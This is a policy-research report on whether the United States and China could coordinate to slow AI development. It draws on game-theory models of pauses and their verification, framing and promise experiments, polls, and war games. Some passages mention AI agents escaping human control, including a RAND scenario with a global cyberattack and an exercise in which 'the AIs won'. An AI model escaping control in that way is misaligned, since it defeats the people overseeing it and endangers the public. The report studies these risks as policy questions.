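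In Sinha's reading, Trump's slogan about winning AI and Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead both amount to setting the winner's advantage to 1. If the two governments thought the advantage was only 0.7, equal rivals could agree to pause at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. But Trump and Bessent may only have been describing what they already believed.

Talk about losing control of AI, by contrast, makes racing look more harmful. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm has been rising since 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, and the creation of government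 safety institutes. But apart from China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, little of this evidence concerns what Chinese leaders think. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the preprint, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest both powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm.

Warnings about AI can also make the prize seem larger. Aschenbrenner argued that once both governments took AGI seriously enough to worry about safety, they would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake. In the RAND model, doubling both *c* and the difference between winning and losing leaves the confidence each country needs unchanged, so warnings help only if they raise the perceived danger by a larger proportion than the perceived prize.

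Both governments also have to see the danger as large. If *c* is 8 for Washington but 1 for Beijing, Beijing accelerates no matter what it expects Washington to do. Washington then can't avoid the danger by holding back, so it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that both countries will have reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, and that they would also need verification.

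### A decisive prize and a secret advance

Critics of cooperation often argue that it would be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who writes that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, which makes deterrence possible. But if a country secretly builds a superintelligence that does what it wants, Ash argues, it has already won, and its rival has no chance to retaliate. Aschenbrenner thought any agreement would be unstable because "breakout", a sudden secret dash to superintelligence, would be too easy and too tempting.

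The post replies that fear of losing can't by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. This is true, but a decisive prize also makes it worse to be the only country holding back, so a government might need to be almost certain that its rival will stop before it would stop too.

Brakel (2024), responding to Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle*, argues that racing for a decisive advantage is dangerous too, because China or Russia would probably attack first if they believed that the United States was about to dominate them permanently. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because they think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless activity. An attack becomes more plausible if a rival's AI is visibly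 improving itself very fast.

Another reply questions whether the prize would last. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If the United States then let China catch up, its advantage would be only temporary. To make it permanent, the United States would have to stop China from building AGI, and the essay asks supporters how they would do that.

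The danger of cheating on a pause depends on verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. A follower that secretly kept working would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because about 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If inspectors discover the cheating early enough, the leader can restart.

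Deterring cheating becomes harder over time, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the follower could catch up in only 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have to watch more closely, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going for almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that two governments could sincerely begin a pause and later have good reason to end it.

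In Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. An American lead in chips would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, whereas in the Leuven model a wider lead can tempt the follower to race. The models reach different conclusions because governments in Gan's model can detect cheating and respond, while those in the Leuven model choose only once. Amodei's plan to negotiate from a wider lead looks better if inspections work than if they don't.

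### False promises and false confidence

China might also talk about cooperation without intending to cooperate. It would gain time if American companies slowed down during the talks, and it could demand looser chip controls in return for continuing them. This is a form of Subversion in which the follower encourages the leader to pause. Brakel accepts that cooperation would be foolish if China would race ahead regardless, but argues that AI safety advocates in Beijing were gaining influence in 2024.

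However, talks don't have to slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten notes that most people who discuss pausing AI want a mutual pause, and that even the campaign group PauseAI mainly asks for an international treaty that China would have to sign. The United States could keep developing AI until China had accepted both limits and inspections. This would protect the United States if China stalled, but not if China signed and then cheated.

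The worry about chips is harder to assess, because Washington has loosened its controls for other reasons. Trump attached a 25 percent fee to sales of H200 chips to China, as Babic and Wong recount. A government willing to trade chips for money might also trade them for a promise of restraint. But refusing to talk about AI safety wouldn't have prevented the H200 sales.

Successful talks bring a different risk, complacency. Suppose years of friendly statements convince Washington that Beijing is 90 percent likely to restrain itself, when the true chance is much lower. Washington would hold back and could get the worst outcome, in which Beijing does not. Even after a good agreement, officials might cut the inspection budget because nothing had gone wrong, while growing computing power was making inspections more important.

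Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, that apparent success in making AI safe could lead governments and companies to stop worrying about its risks. They compare this to the way decades without nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence will never fail. A country that is racing can become complacent too, so this danger is an argument against careless restraint more than against restraint in general.

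Some kinds of cooperation are also hard to exploit. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to prevent that. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could signal good intentions and would reduce the danger even if China continued to race.

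### How likely does success have to be?

A pseudonymous blogger used a simulation to estimate when campaigning for a joint AI project would be better than racing. The simulation scores human extinction as 0 and a joint project that avoids it as 1. An American victory that avoids extinction scores 0.95 on average, and a Chinese one 0.8. In the simulation, the risk of extinction is 10 percent if the United States wins a race, 20 percent if China does and 2 percent with a joint project.

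Racing scores an average of 0.754. If the United States stays out and China builds the technology alone, the average is 0.722, since the blogger assumes that China would be somewhat more careful without a rival. Campaigning for a joint project scores 0.748 if it has a 10 percent chance of success and 0.774 if it has a 20 percent chance. The blogger concluded that advocacy beats racing if the chance of success is at least 20 percent. But the simulation covered only those two values, and its averages imply that the two strategies are equally good at about 12 percent.

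Even that threshold depends on the assumption that the United States won't race if the campaign fails. If the United States could ask for a joint project, be refused and then race without having lost any time, almost any chance of success would justify asking. The threshold is meaningful only if asking has a drawback, such as months of lost progress.

The risk estimates matter even more. If an American victory carried a 20 percent risk of extinction instead of 10 percent, racing would average about 0.70, which is worse than staying out. Campaigning would then be better than racing even if it had no chance of success. The blogger put the risk at about 55 percent but used a lower figure in the simulation.

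The formal models are sensitive to the same assumption. Beliefs about the rival can matter only if a government thinks that racing alone would probably do it more harm than good, which depends mainly on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its AI and how much it values winning. If the danger looks large enough, the speed and cost of inspections determine how much trust is needed. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny and the prize permanent has no reason to want a joint limit, even if it is common knowledge that China would accept one. Such a person would have to be convinced of the danger before talk of cooperation could influence them.

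## Do people cooperate more when cooperation is made prominent?

In laboratory games, people often cooperate more when someone draws attention to cooperation, mainly because they then expect the other player to cooperate too. Drawing attention to cooperation seldom helps if cheating pays well or if the players want different kinds of agreement. Most of the participants were students playing for small sums, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about governments.

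### The same game under two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They told some participants it was the Community Game and others it was the Wall Street Game, but everyone played by the same rules. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, and most of them ended up with fewer points.

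Liberman and colleagues found that the game's name made a difference, both in the first round and over the whole game, among American college students and among Israeli pilots and their instructors. They asked other people to predict how the participants would play, based on the participants' reputations. The predictions did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who didn't, and the predictors expected the name to matter much less than it did.

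The name might have made participants want to cooperate, or it might have changed what each expected the other to do. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tested these explanations with a prisoner's dilemma called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. When both players chose at the same time, the Community name again led to more cooperation. The difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other or when only one of them had a choice. If the name made people want to cooperate, it should have had an effect in those cases too. It seems to have an effect only when people have to guess what the other player will do, which suggests that it changes their expectations.

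In a true prisoner's dilemma, beliefs about the other player shouldn't affect anyone's choice. They can in an experiment because the payoffs are only sums of money, which leave out feelings such as guilt. Suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate, and a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 5. Someone who would feel guilty enough to value that 5 at only 3 is in effect playing an assurance game, and will cooperate if she trusts her partner enough. Many participants probably feel something like this. A government that felt no guilt and feared no retaliation would have no reason to choose differently because of the game's name.

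The test may not separate beliefs from preferences as cleanly as it appears to. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which participants said in advance how they would respond to each possible choice by the other player. They acted more selfishly than one would expect from their beliefs, apparently because their focus shifted from sharing equally to matching the other player's choice. If taking turns has a similar effect, Ellingsen's participants may have ignored the game's name partly because they were following a different norm.

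Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, asked participants directly about their beliefs in a game where one player decides how much to contribute before the others do. Contributions were lowest when they called it the Community game and called the leader a "first mover", mainly because leaders gave less and followers then did too. An earlier version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reports that the effect of the name disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players believed about each other. This is further evidence that names affect behavior by changing beliefs, but here the friendlier name made people expect less of each other.

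### Reminders that only one person sees

If names work by changing what people expect of each other, a private reminder of cooperation should do little. *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Belaus, Reyna and Freidin, 2018) reports an attempt to repeat a 2003 experiment by Kay and Ross in which such a reminder did have an effect. The original experiment had only 56 participants, and the new one had 346 students in Córdoba, Argentina.

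The students first rearranged 24 jumbled sentences, 16 of which contained words related to cooperation for some students and competition for others. They then read about a prisoner's dilemma, guessed how many other people would cooperate, and said what they would do themselves. Students who had read the cooperative words expected 51 percent of others to cooperate, compared with 53 percent among those who had read the competitive words. What the two groups said they would do hardly differed either. A second experiment, in which 110 people played for money, also found no effect.

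Belaus and colleagues had to guess at some details of the original experiment because Kay and Ross no longer had their materials. The new experiment had a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. About 40 percent of the students misunderstood at least part of the game, and leaving them out didn't change the result.

The sentences may have failed because the students had no reason to think anyone else had read the same words. Or a few words in a puzzle may be too weak a cue to affect anyone. Either way, the result counts against the simplest version of Sourbut's conjecture, that officials cooperate more just because they come across the idea more often.

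### A messenger or a loudspeaker

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) varied what people knew about each other's knowledge. They ran four experiments on a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one, a butcher and a baker could each do their usual work or take a risk on hot dogs, which paid off only if the butcher made the sausages and the baker made the buns. Whether the risk was worth taking depended on that day's price.

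*Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that about 10 percent of participants took the risk of cooperating when they knew the price but had no reason to think their partner did. In two other versions, a messenger also told them something about what their partner knew, and just under half took the risk. More did so when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

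This supports Chwe's argument for public announcements. But much of the improvement came without the loudspeaker, when people learned that their partner also knew the price. Private diplomacy could give governments the same kind of knowledge. Such limited knowledge was useless in the electronic mail game, but many real people were willing to act on it.

People can also mistake private knowledge for common knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards could see each other, 89.5 percent of viewers agreed that it was justified to say "he knows that she knows that he knows", and so on forever. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5 percent still agreed, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything.

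An official in Washington who has read dozens of articles about a joint speed limit on AI could make the same error. She might assume that her counterpart in Beijing knows the idea as well as she does and knows that she takes it seriously, when he has barely heard of it.

### When do people believe a promise?

Charness tested Aumann's claim that a promise to cooperate is worthless if the speaker would gain from being believed whether or not they meant to keep it. His 252 participants, mostly students in Barcelona, played ten rounds with changing partners. In most versions, one player in each pair first wrote down what they intended to do, and the other read it before choosing.

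Charness tried three sets of payoffs for the assurance game. In the first, a player had to be at least 2/3 sure that the other would cooperate for cooperating to make sense, the same threshold as in the AI game between Washington and Beijing. With those payoffs, both players cooperated 21 percent of the time without promises and 84 percent of the time with them. In the riskiest version, a player needed to be 7/8 sure, but promises worked just as well. The table shows the results for all the versions.

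| Version | Promised to cooperate | Individual choices to cooperate | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no promises | – | 35% | 16% |
| Assurance game, promise before choice | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Assurance game, choice before promise | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Aumann was therefore wrong about how most people behave in the assurance game. But in the prisoner's dilemma, people made promises almost as often and then broke nearly all of them, and their partners expected this. So if the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither feels bound by anything else, announcing a willingness to cooperate will probably achieve nothing.

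The timing of the promise made a large difference. When players knew that the speaker had chosen before making the promise, two of the six groups still cooperated almost all the time, two stopped trusting anyone and soon settled into the cautious choice, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. A government may respond in the same way to a foreign minister who calls for cooperation after colleagues have already settled the export rules.

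When players couldn't make promises, cooperation declined with repetition. The share of cooperative choices fell from 55–60 percent in the first two rounds to 35–40 percent in the last two, and joint cooperation fell to about 10 percent. When someone in each pair made a new promise before each choice, cooperation changed little over the ten rounds. Because the promises were renewed each time, this result doesn't show how long the effect of a single promise would have lasted.

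Clark, Kay and Sefton found promises less effective. As Charness recounts, they let both players send messages in a similar game, and even when both had announced that they would cooperate, only 50 percent of their choices were cooperative. The figure was 96 percent in another game, where a player who planned to be cautious had nothing to gain from the other's cooperation and so no reason to lie. Aumann's argument would predict this difference, and the AI game is more like the first game.

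Charness then used Clark's payoffs with his own method, in which messages are written and only one player sends them. Both players cooperated 84 percent of the time. He couldn't tell whether this was because the promises were written, because they went in only one direction, or because the students in Barcelona trusted each other more. Since the effect of promises varied so much across groups of students, diplomats can't assume that promises would work as well between governments.

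Duffy and Feltovich's *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with information about what the other player did in the previous round. Messages helped more in games where players had good reason to believe them, and information about past behaviour helped more in the other games.

### When the players prefer different agreements

Two players may both want an agreement but disagree about which one. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even a tiny disagreement makes it much harder to coordinate on a focal point. In a trial in Chicago, they asked people to name the same building as a partner. When the payoffs were equal, 90 percent chose the Sears Tower, the city's most famous skyscraper, but only 60 percent did when the payoffs were very slightly unequal.

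They also ran a simpler version in which players chose between X and Y. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, perhaps because it comes first in the alphabet. Two players picked at random would have matched 64 percent of the time. When a match paid one player $5 and the other $6, with the letter deciding who got more, the matching rate fell to 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

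Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, got similar results with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, who chose between A and B. They also varied the amount of money:

| Payoff for matching | Chance of a match, equal payoffs | Chance of a match, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| About £0.50 each | 75% | 50% |
| About £5 each | 72% | 50% |
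| About £15 each | 96% | 50% |

A larger prize made people more likely to rely on the obvious choice when the players' payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that inequality makes players think more as individuals and less as a team. They may stop noticing which option is obvious, or doubt that the other player will choose it.

An unequal pair could still cooperate despite these results. Unlike these players, governments can negotiate, and one can compensate the other. But the United States and China would probably disagree about what kind of AI limit to accept. A freeze at present capabilities would keep the United States ahead, while an equal cap on computing power would remove most of its advantage. Making one of these options more prominent wouldn't settle the disagreement. Prominence might be enough to help them agree on an incident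 hotline, since neither country has much reason to prefer one design to another.

Penczynski and colleagues (2021) tried to make the players' shared interest stand out in games of this kind by showing it as a separate part of the payoff. This improved coordination, though disagreement about the rest of the payoff still reduced it somewhat. Their experiment is probably the closest to what Sourbut recommends, since it draws attention to what both sides stand to gain.

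### From students to governments

The small sums involved are an obvious reason to doubt that these results apply to governments. In Charness's riskiest game, someone who cooperated alone earned about 50 cents less than they would have by playing safe. Larger prizes don't always change behaviour, however. List's *Friend or Foe?* (2006) examined an American television game show in which two contestants each chose whether to share their winnings or try to take everything, and found that the amount of money did not significantly affect their choices. But no contestant risked losing a war or control of a superintelligence, and a government facing that kind of loss might demand far more certainty than a contestant would.

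Participants also knew almost nothing about each other, so the game's name may have been their best clue to what the other player would do. The American and Chinese governments have decades of experience with each other, and their intelligence services look for better evidence of what the other government will do.

Suppose a friendly name would raise a player's estimate that a stranger will cooperate from 50 to 70 percent. That would be enough in the original AI game, which requires 67 percent. But if a government's experience with its rival had led it to expect only a 10 percent chance of cooperation, the same evidence, given the same weight, would raise its estimate to about 21 percent, and it would still race. If early detection of cheating lowered the requirement to 33 percent, a government that started at 20 percent would end up at about 37 percent and could choose restraint. So the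 friendly name might still matter, but only combined with inspections or an earlier gain in trust.

Even good intelligence leaves room for doubt, because it is easier to count chips using satellites and informants than to predict a president's decision. Past behaviour is also a poorer guide to what governments will do about AI than to what they will do in an old territorial dispute, since neither government has ever had to decide whether to stop short of superintelligence. In Liberman's experiment, people who relied on reputations predicted poorly. Analysts who are confident they know what kind of government they are dealing with could make the same mistake.

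Governments also employ staff to think carefully about decisions. These staff should be less likely than the students in Córdoba to misunderstand the payoffs, and perhaps less likely to let a name sway them. But each government's policy depends on many people, and coordination can be harder with more people. Charness cites experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues in which small fixed groups learned to make the choice that was best for everyone, while large groups failed to.

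Of all these participants, Liberman's pilots are the most like the people who would make decisions about national security, and their results show that the effect was not limited to students. But the pilots were playing for themselves, whereas a president has to answer to voters, party leaders and generals, some of whom may see any restraint as surrender. A president who expected China to cooperate might still refuse to cooperate because he expected his own supporters to object.

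In other ways, governments are better placed to cooperate than strangers in a laboratory. Charness points out that people outside the laboratory often have reputations to protect. The United States and China will have to deal with each other on trade and other matters for years, so each can punish the other for breaking a promise. Charness's participants could only tick a box, but the two governments can write detailed agreements and inspect each other's data centres.

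Liberman and colleagues also had nothing to gain from either name they gave the game, and each player could assume that the other had heard the same one. In US-China relations, one of the two governments usually chooses the description, as when Trump talks about winning AI or a Chinese official calls for solidarity. The other government has to ask why its rival chose that description, so it is more like one of the promises Charness studied than a name on an instruction sheet. A joint description from both presidents would be closer to what Liberman tested, though each government might still suspect that the other had agreed to it for its own reasons.

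## How do voters and mock decision-makers respond to AI race framing?

Students may cooperate more when a game has a friendlier name, but Americans who read about an AI arms race with China barely changed their minds about it. In war games, players disagree about whether the United States should race, mostly depending on whether they worry more about China or about AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether voters or players would choose differently if a cooperative option were easier to see.

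### Three articles about an arms race

The most direct experiment is also an old one. Zhang and Dafoe ran it on 2,000 Americans for a 2019 report on public attitudes to AI, several years before ChatGPT. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short continuations:

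- The *nationalist* text argued for investing much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a White House security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The *war-risk* text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk calling competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The *common-humanity* text gave the same warning in the same words, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

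Participants then gave their views on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. The table shows the share who agreed with each, calculated from the answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

| Text | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
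|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Only the war-risk text had an effect that Zhang and Dafoe could distinguish from chance. They report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, though the share who agreed fell by only about 3 points and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent probably refers to the average answer on a scale from −2 to 2. That average started at only about 0.6, so a drop of 0.2 was a large proportion of it.

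Even this effect may be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared each of three texts with the control group on two questions. If none of the texts had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the six comparisons would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. It is also odd that Musk's quotation had an effect and Hawking's did not, since the two texts were otherwise identical.

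The experiment can't rule out modest effects. With about 500 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a change in the share who agreed only if that change was about 9 percentage points or more. It would probably have missed a shift of 4 or 5 points, which could matter to a politician in a close race.

The experiment compared different reactions to an arms race and didn't vary how prominent cooperation was, which is a bigger problem for Sourbut's conjecture. All four groups read that an arms race was beginning, so nobody considered the policies without the race narrative. None of the texts described a cooperative option, so participants first read about joint research or common safety standards in the question itself, which was the same for everyone.

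Respondents' support for more military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China, with a correlation of −0.05. Among people who had read the war-risk text, the correlation was −0.12, still very weak, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race would have to explain the trade-off, for instance that military investment makes cooperation less likely. If officials think the same way, they might sincerely support a joint limit on AI while also approving measures that make it harder to reach.

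Zhang and Dafoe also asked people how likely they thought it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. The average answer ranged from 40 percent, for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy, to 48 percent, for making AI systems safe and consistent with human values. In the original AI game, restraint requires 67 percent confidence, so a government as doubtful as these respondents would race.

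No newer experiment in either country appears to vary the race narrative and then measure support for an agreement. A more recent American experiment had people read articles about either AI's benefits or its risks, and found that such articles can influence opinion. But people can become more afraid of AI without becoming more willing to trust China.

### Leadership, but at what price?

Recent polls show that Americans will endorse both leadership and restraint on AI, depending on the question, but they can't isolate the effect of AI race framing. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 72 percent rated it at least 6 out of 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a competition the country must win.

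Enthusiasm seemed much weaker a year later, mostly because the two polls used different thresholds for importance. In June 2026, 43 percent of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The polls are therefore poor evidence that the race narrative lost support in between.

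Neither question mentioned a trade-off, but an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* did. When American voters had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) had reported a similar pattern the previous month, but that poll was commissioned by an alliance of creative organisations that wants limits on AI and so had an interest in the result.

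Politicians therefore have some freedom, because they can accurately cite public opinion in support of either racing or restraint. This also suggests that a debate about whether America should lead will go differently from one about what it should give up to do so. Support for stricter American rules may not extend to a joint limit with China, since someone who would accept falling behind China for the sake of safety might still expect it to cheat on an agreement.

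American voters seem open to cooperation in general. Sagatelova and Guha's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, a report on polling for the think tank Third Way, found that voters want to work with China where the two countries' interests align. They attach conditions, though, and expect the United States to gain concrete benefits such as jobs, which an incident hotline would not provide.

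Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Republicans may have picked up Trump's talk of dominance, or Trump may be telling them what they already believed. The age gap was even larger, at 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30. Both age groups have heard Trump, so exposure to his rhetoric alone probably doesn't explain that gap.

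Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead in AI has not convinced most people. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced and 12 percent thought the United States was. A voter who thinks America is behind might want it to speed up, but might also see more to gain from a mutual freeze than a president who thinks the country is ahead would.

### Voters in both countries

Chinese public opinion matters too, since research suggests that even China's authoritarian government is sensitive to it. The best comparison comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

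The survey was a *conjoint experiment*. Each participant saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The proposals varied independently in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let Lundgren and Tallberg work out how much each feature affected a proposal's chance of being chosen. They repeated the exercise for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

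Across the seven countries, putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. Making the rules international rather than national raised it by only about a quarter as much. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, but in the two countries that would have to agree on a limit, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

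Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences tend to reflect their country's competitive position. Brazilians have little to lose from international AI rules because Brazil has no lead to protect, while American and Chinese citizens may suspect that the rules would hold back their own companies. That would fit the hypothesis that interests decide, but the survey did not test this explanation directly.

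The Chinese result is some evidence against the idea that making cooperation prominent is enough to make it popular. Beijing has publicly promoted international cooperation on AI and a central role for the United Nations, so if official talk increased support, we would expect to see that in China. But many of the participants may never have heard of these proposals. They may also have taken "international" to mean rules written by foreigners. The survey did not include a proposal for equal limits on American and Chinese companies, which might have been more popular.

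The gap between the countries is narrower on safety. Americans strongly preferred proposals that put safety first. Chinese participants leaned the same way, but too weakly for Lundgren and Tallberg to rule out chance. Both countries were among those with the highest support for regulating AI at all. Each government could therefore probably count on public support for the parallel steps that MacCarthy and Schonander favour.

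Warnings about AI may not make people favour restraint, however. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky were keener on putting safety first. But Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, and found that those who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have.

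This is only a correlation, and people who follow the news closely might both see more danger in AI and be more accustomed to its military use. The correlation still conflicts with the simplest reading of Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk result, that frightening people about an arms race makes them want fewer weapons. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use in all nine countries, so an agreement to keep humans in charge of weapons would probably meet little public resistance.

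Actions may influence opinion more than talk does. Chinese attitudes towards the United States changed after the two governments agreed to reduce tariffs in May 2025, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*. This fits the hypothesis that public opinion follows decisions. In the survey, 56 percent of Chinese participants named trade and economic ties as the most important basis for relations, and 27 percent named common security interests. An agreement on AI safety would fall under security interests, which fewer participants chose.

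### Officials around a table

RAND runs a series of two-hour war games in which players, including policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, respond to a crisis involving AGI. Girven, one of the organisers, counts 52 sessions covering nine scenarios. They total more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session.

In a scenario called Two Moonshots, players advise the US president. They learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

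In six runs of the game in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an *entente*, or understanding, with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response.

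The formal models would predict this. The players had all received the same news, so their disagreement must have come largely from what they already believed about the danger and the prize. Telling them about a possible deal might not have changed many minds.

But we can't infer from this result how often real officials would seek an entente, because the designers chose what the players would worry about. The game starts with a kind of Chinese crash programme that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of. A session that began with a Chinese offer of mutual inspections might have gone very differently. Girven says the game is meant for preparedness, not prediction.

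Other games in the series involve a different threat. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents that have escaped human control launch a global cyberattack. For a later report, also titled *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, with 119 participants, including senior officials. Both emergencies would also threaten China, so participants might think of cooperation more readily. But comparing these games with Two Moonshots wouldn't isolate the effect of having cooperation in mind, because the American interest in cooperating also differs.

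Taking part in an exercise can make some options more familiar. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players run governments and AI companies in a race to advanced AI. It is designed to explore possible futures and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so players who negotiate a treaty may have recognised the intended lesson. An exercise could also make intervention more familiar. CNAS (2026) recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, but its proposed exercise would give officials practice in deciding when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development.

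The roles in an exercise can almost determine its outcome. One player described two exercises from AI Futures. In one, a worried and competent American president led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was worried and competent, but the Americans behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. Two games can't establish much, but they suggest that it matters which government wants restraint and that one willing government may not be enough.

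A game can also involve both AI and China without being about an AI race. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) had players from government, the armed forces and industry decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. The game is about how AI might affect a conflict, and it provides little evidence on whether the US and China would agree to limit AI development.

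### The experiment that is missing

None of these exercises seems to have varied only the visibility of a cooperative option, though that would be easy to do. In RAND's games, players discuss courses of action that their staff present, much as a real president does. The organisers could list a specific joint step, such as a verified limit on training, in half of the sessions and omit it from the rest. If players proposed the step just as often when it wasn't listed, making it more prominent had no effect.

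A third version could tell the players that the Chinese side has the same option on its list and knows that they have it too. Sourbut's conjecture combines salience with common knowledge, and this version would separate their effects. Ideally, real Chinese players in another room would make their own choice, because an American team that only imagines Beijing's reaction never finds out whether it was wrong.

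The main practical difficulty is sample size, because each session produces one group decision, however many people are in the room. If RAND had split all 52 of its sessions into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected a difference only if the option raised the rate of cooperation by at least about 40 percentage points. A survey can reach far more people, and about 1,600 in each group would be enough to detect a change of 5 points.

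Those people should include some who work in government. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, many local American policymakers said they felt unprepared to deal with AI. Officials who haven't formed a view might respond more to a new option than experts who have argued about the subject for years. Recruiting serving officials in China would be much harder. *Track II dialogues*, unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from both countries, might be the nearest substitute.

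Even in a well-designed game, players don't face the real consequences of their choices. A mock adviser who recommends an entente doesn't have to defend it before Congress or explain it to a company that loses billions of dollars. The organisers could make the choice somewhat more consequential by paying players according to how well their country does, or by carrying losses over into later sessions. They could also check a few weeks later whether players still remember the option, since a real official would have to think of it months after reading the briefing, while considering a dozen competing proposals.

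## Did public proposals for cooperation change Cold War decisions?

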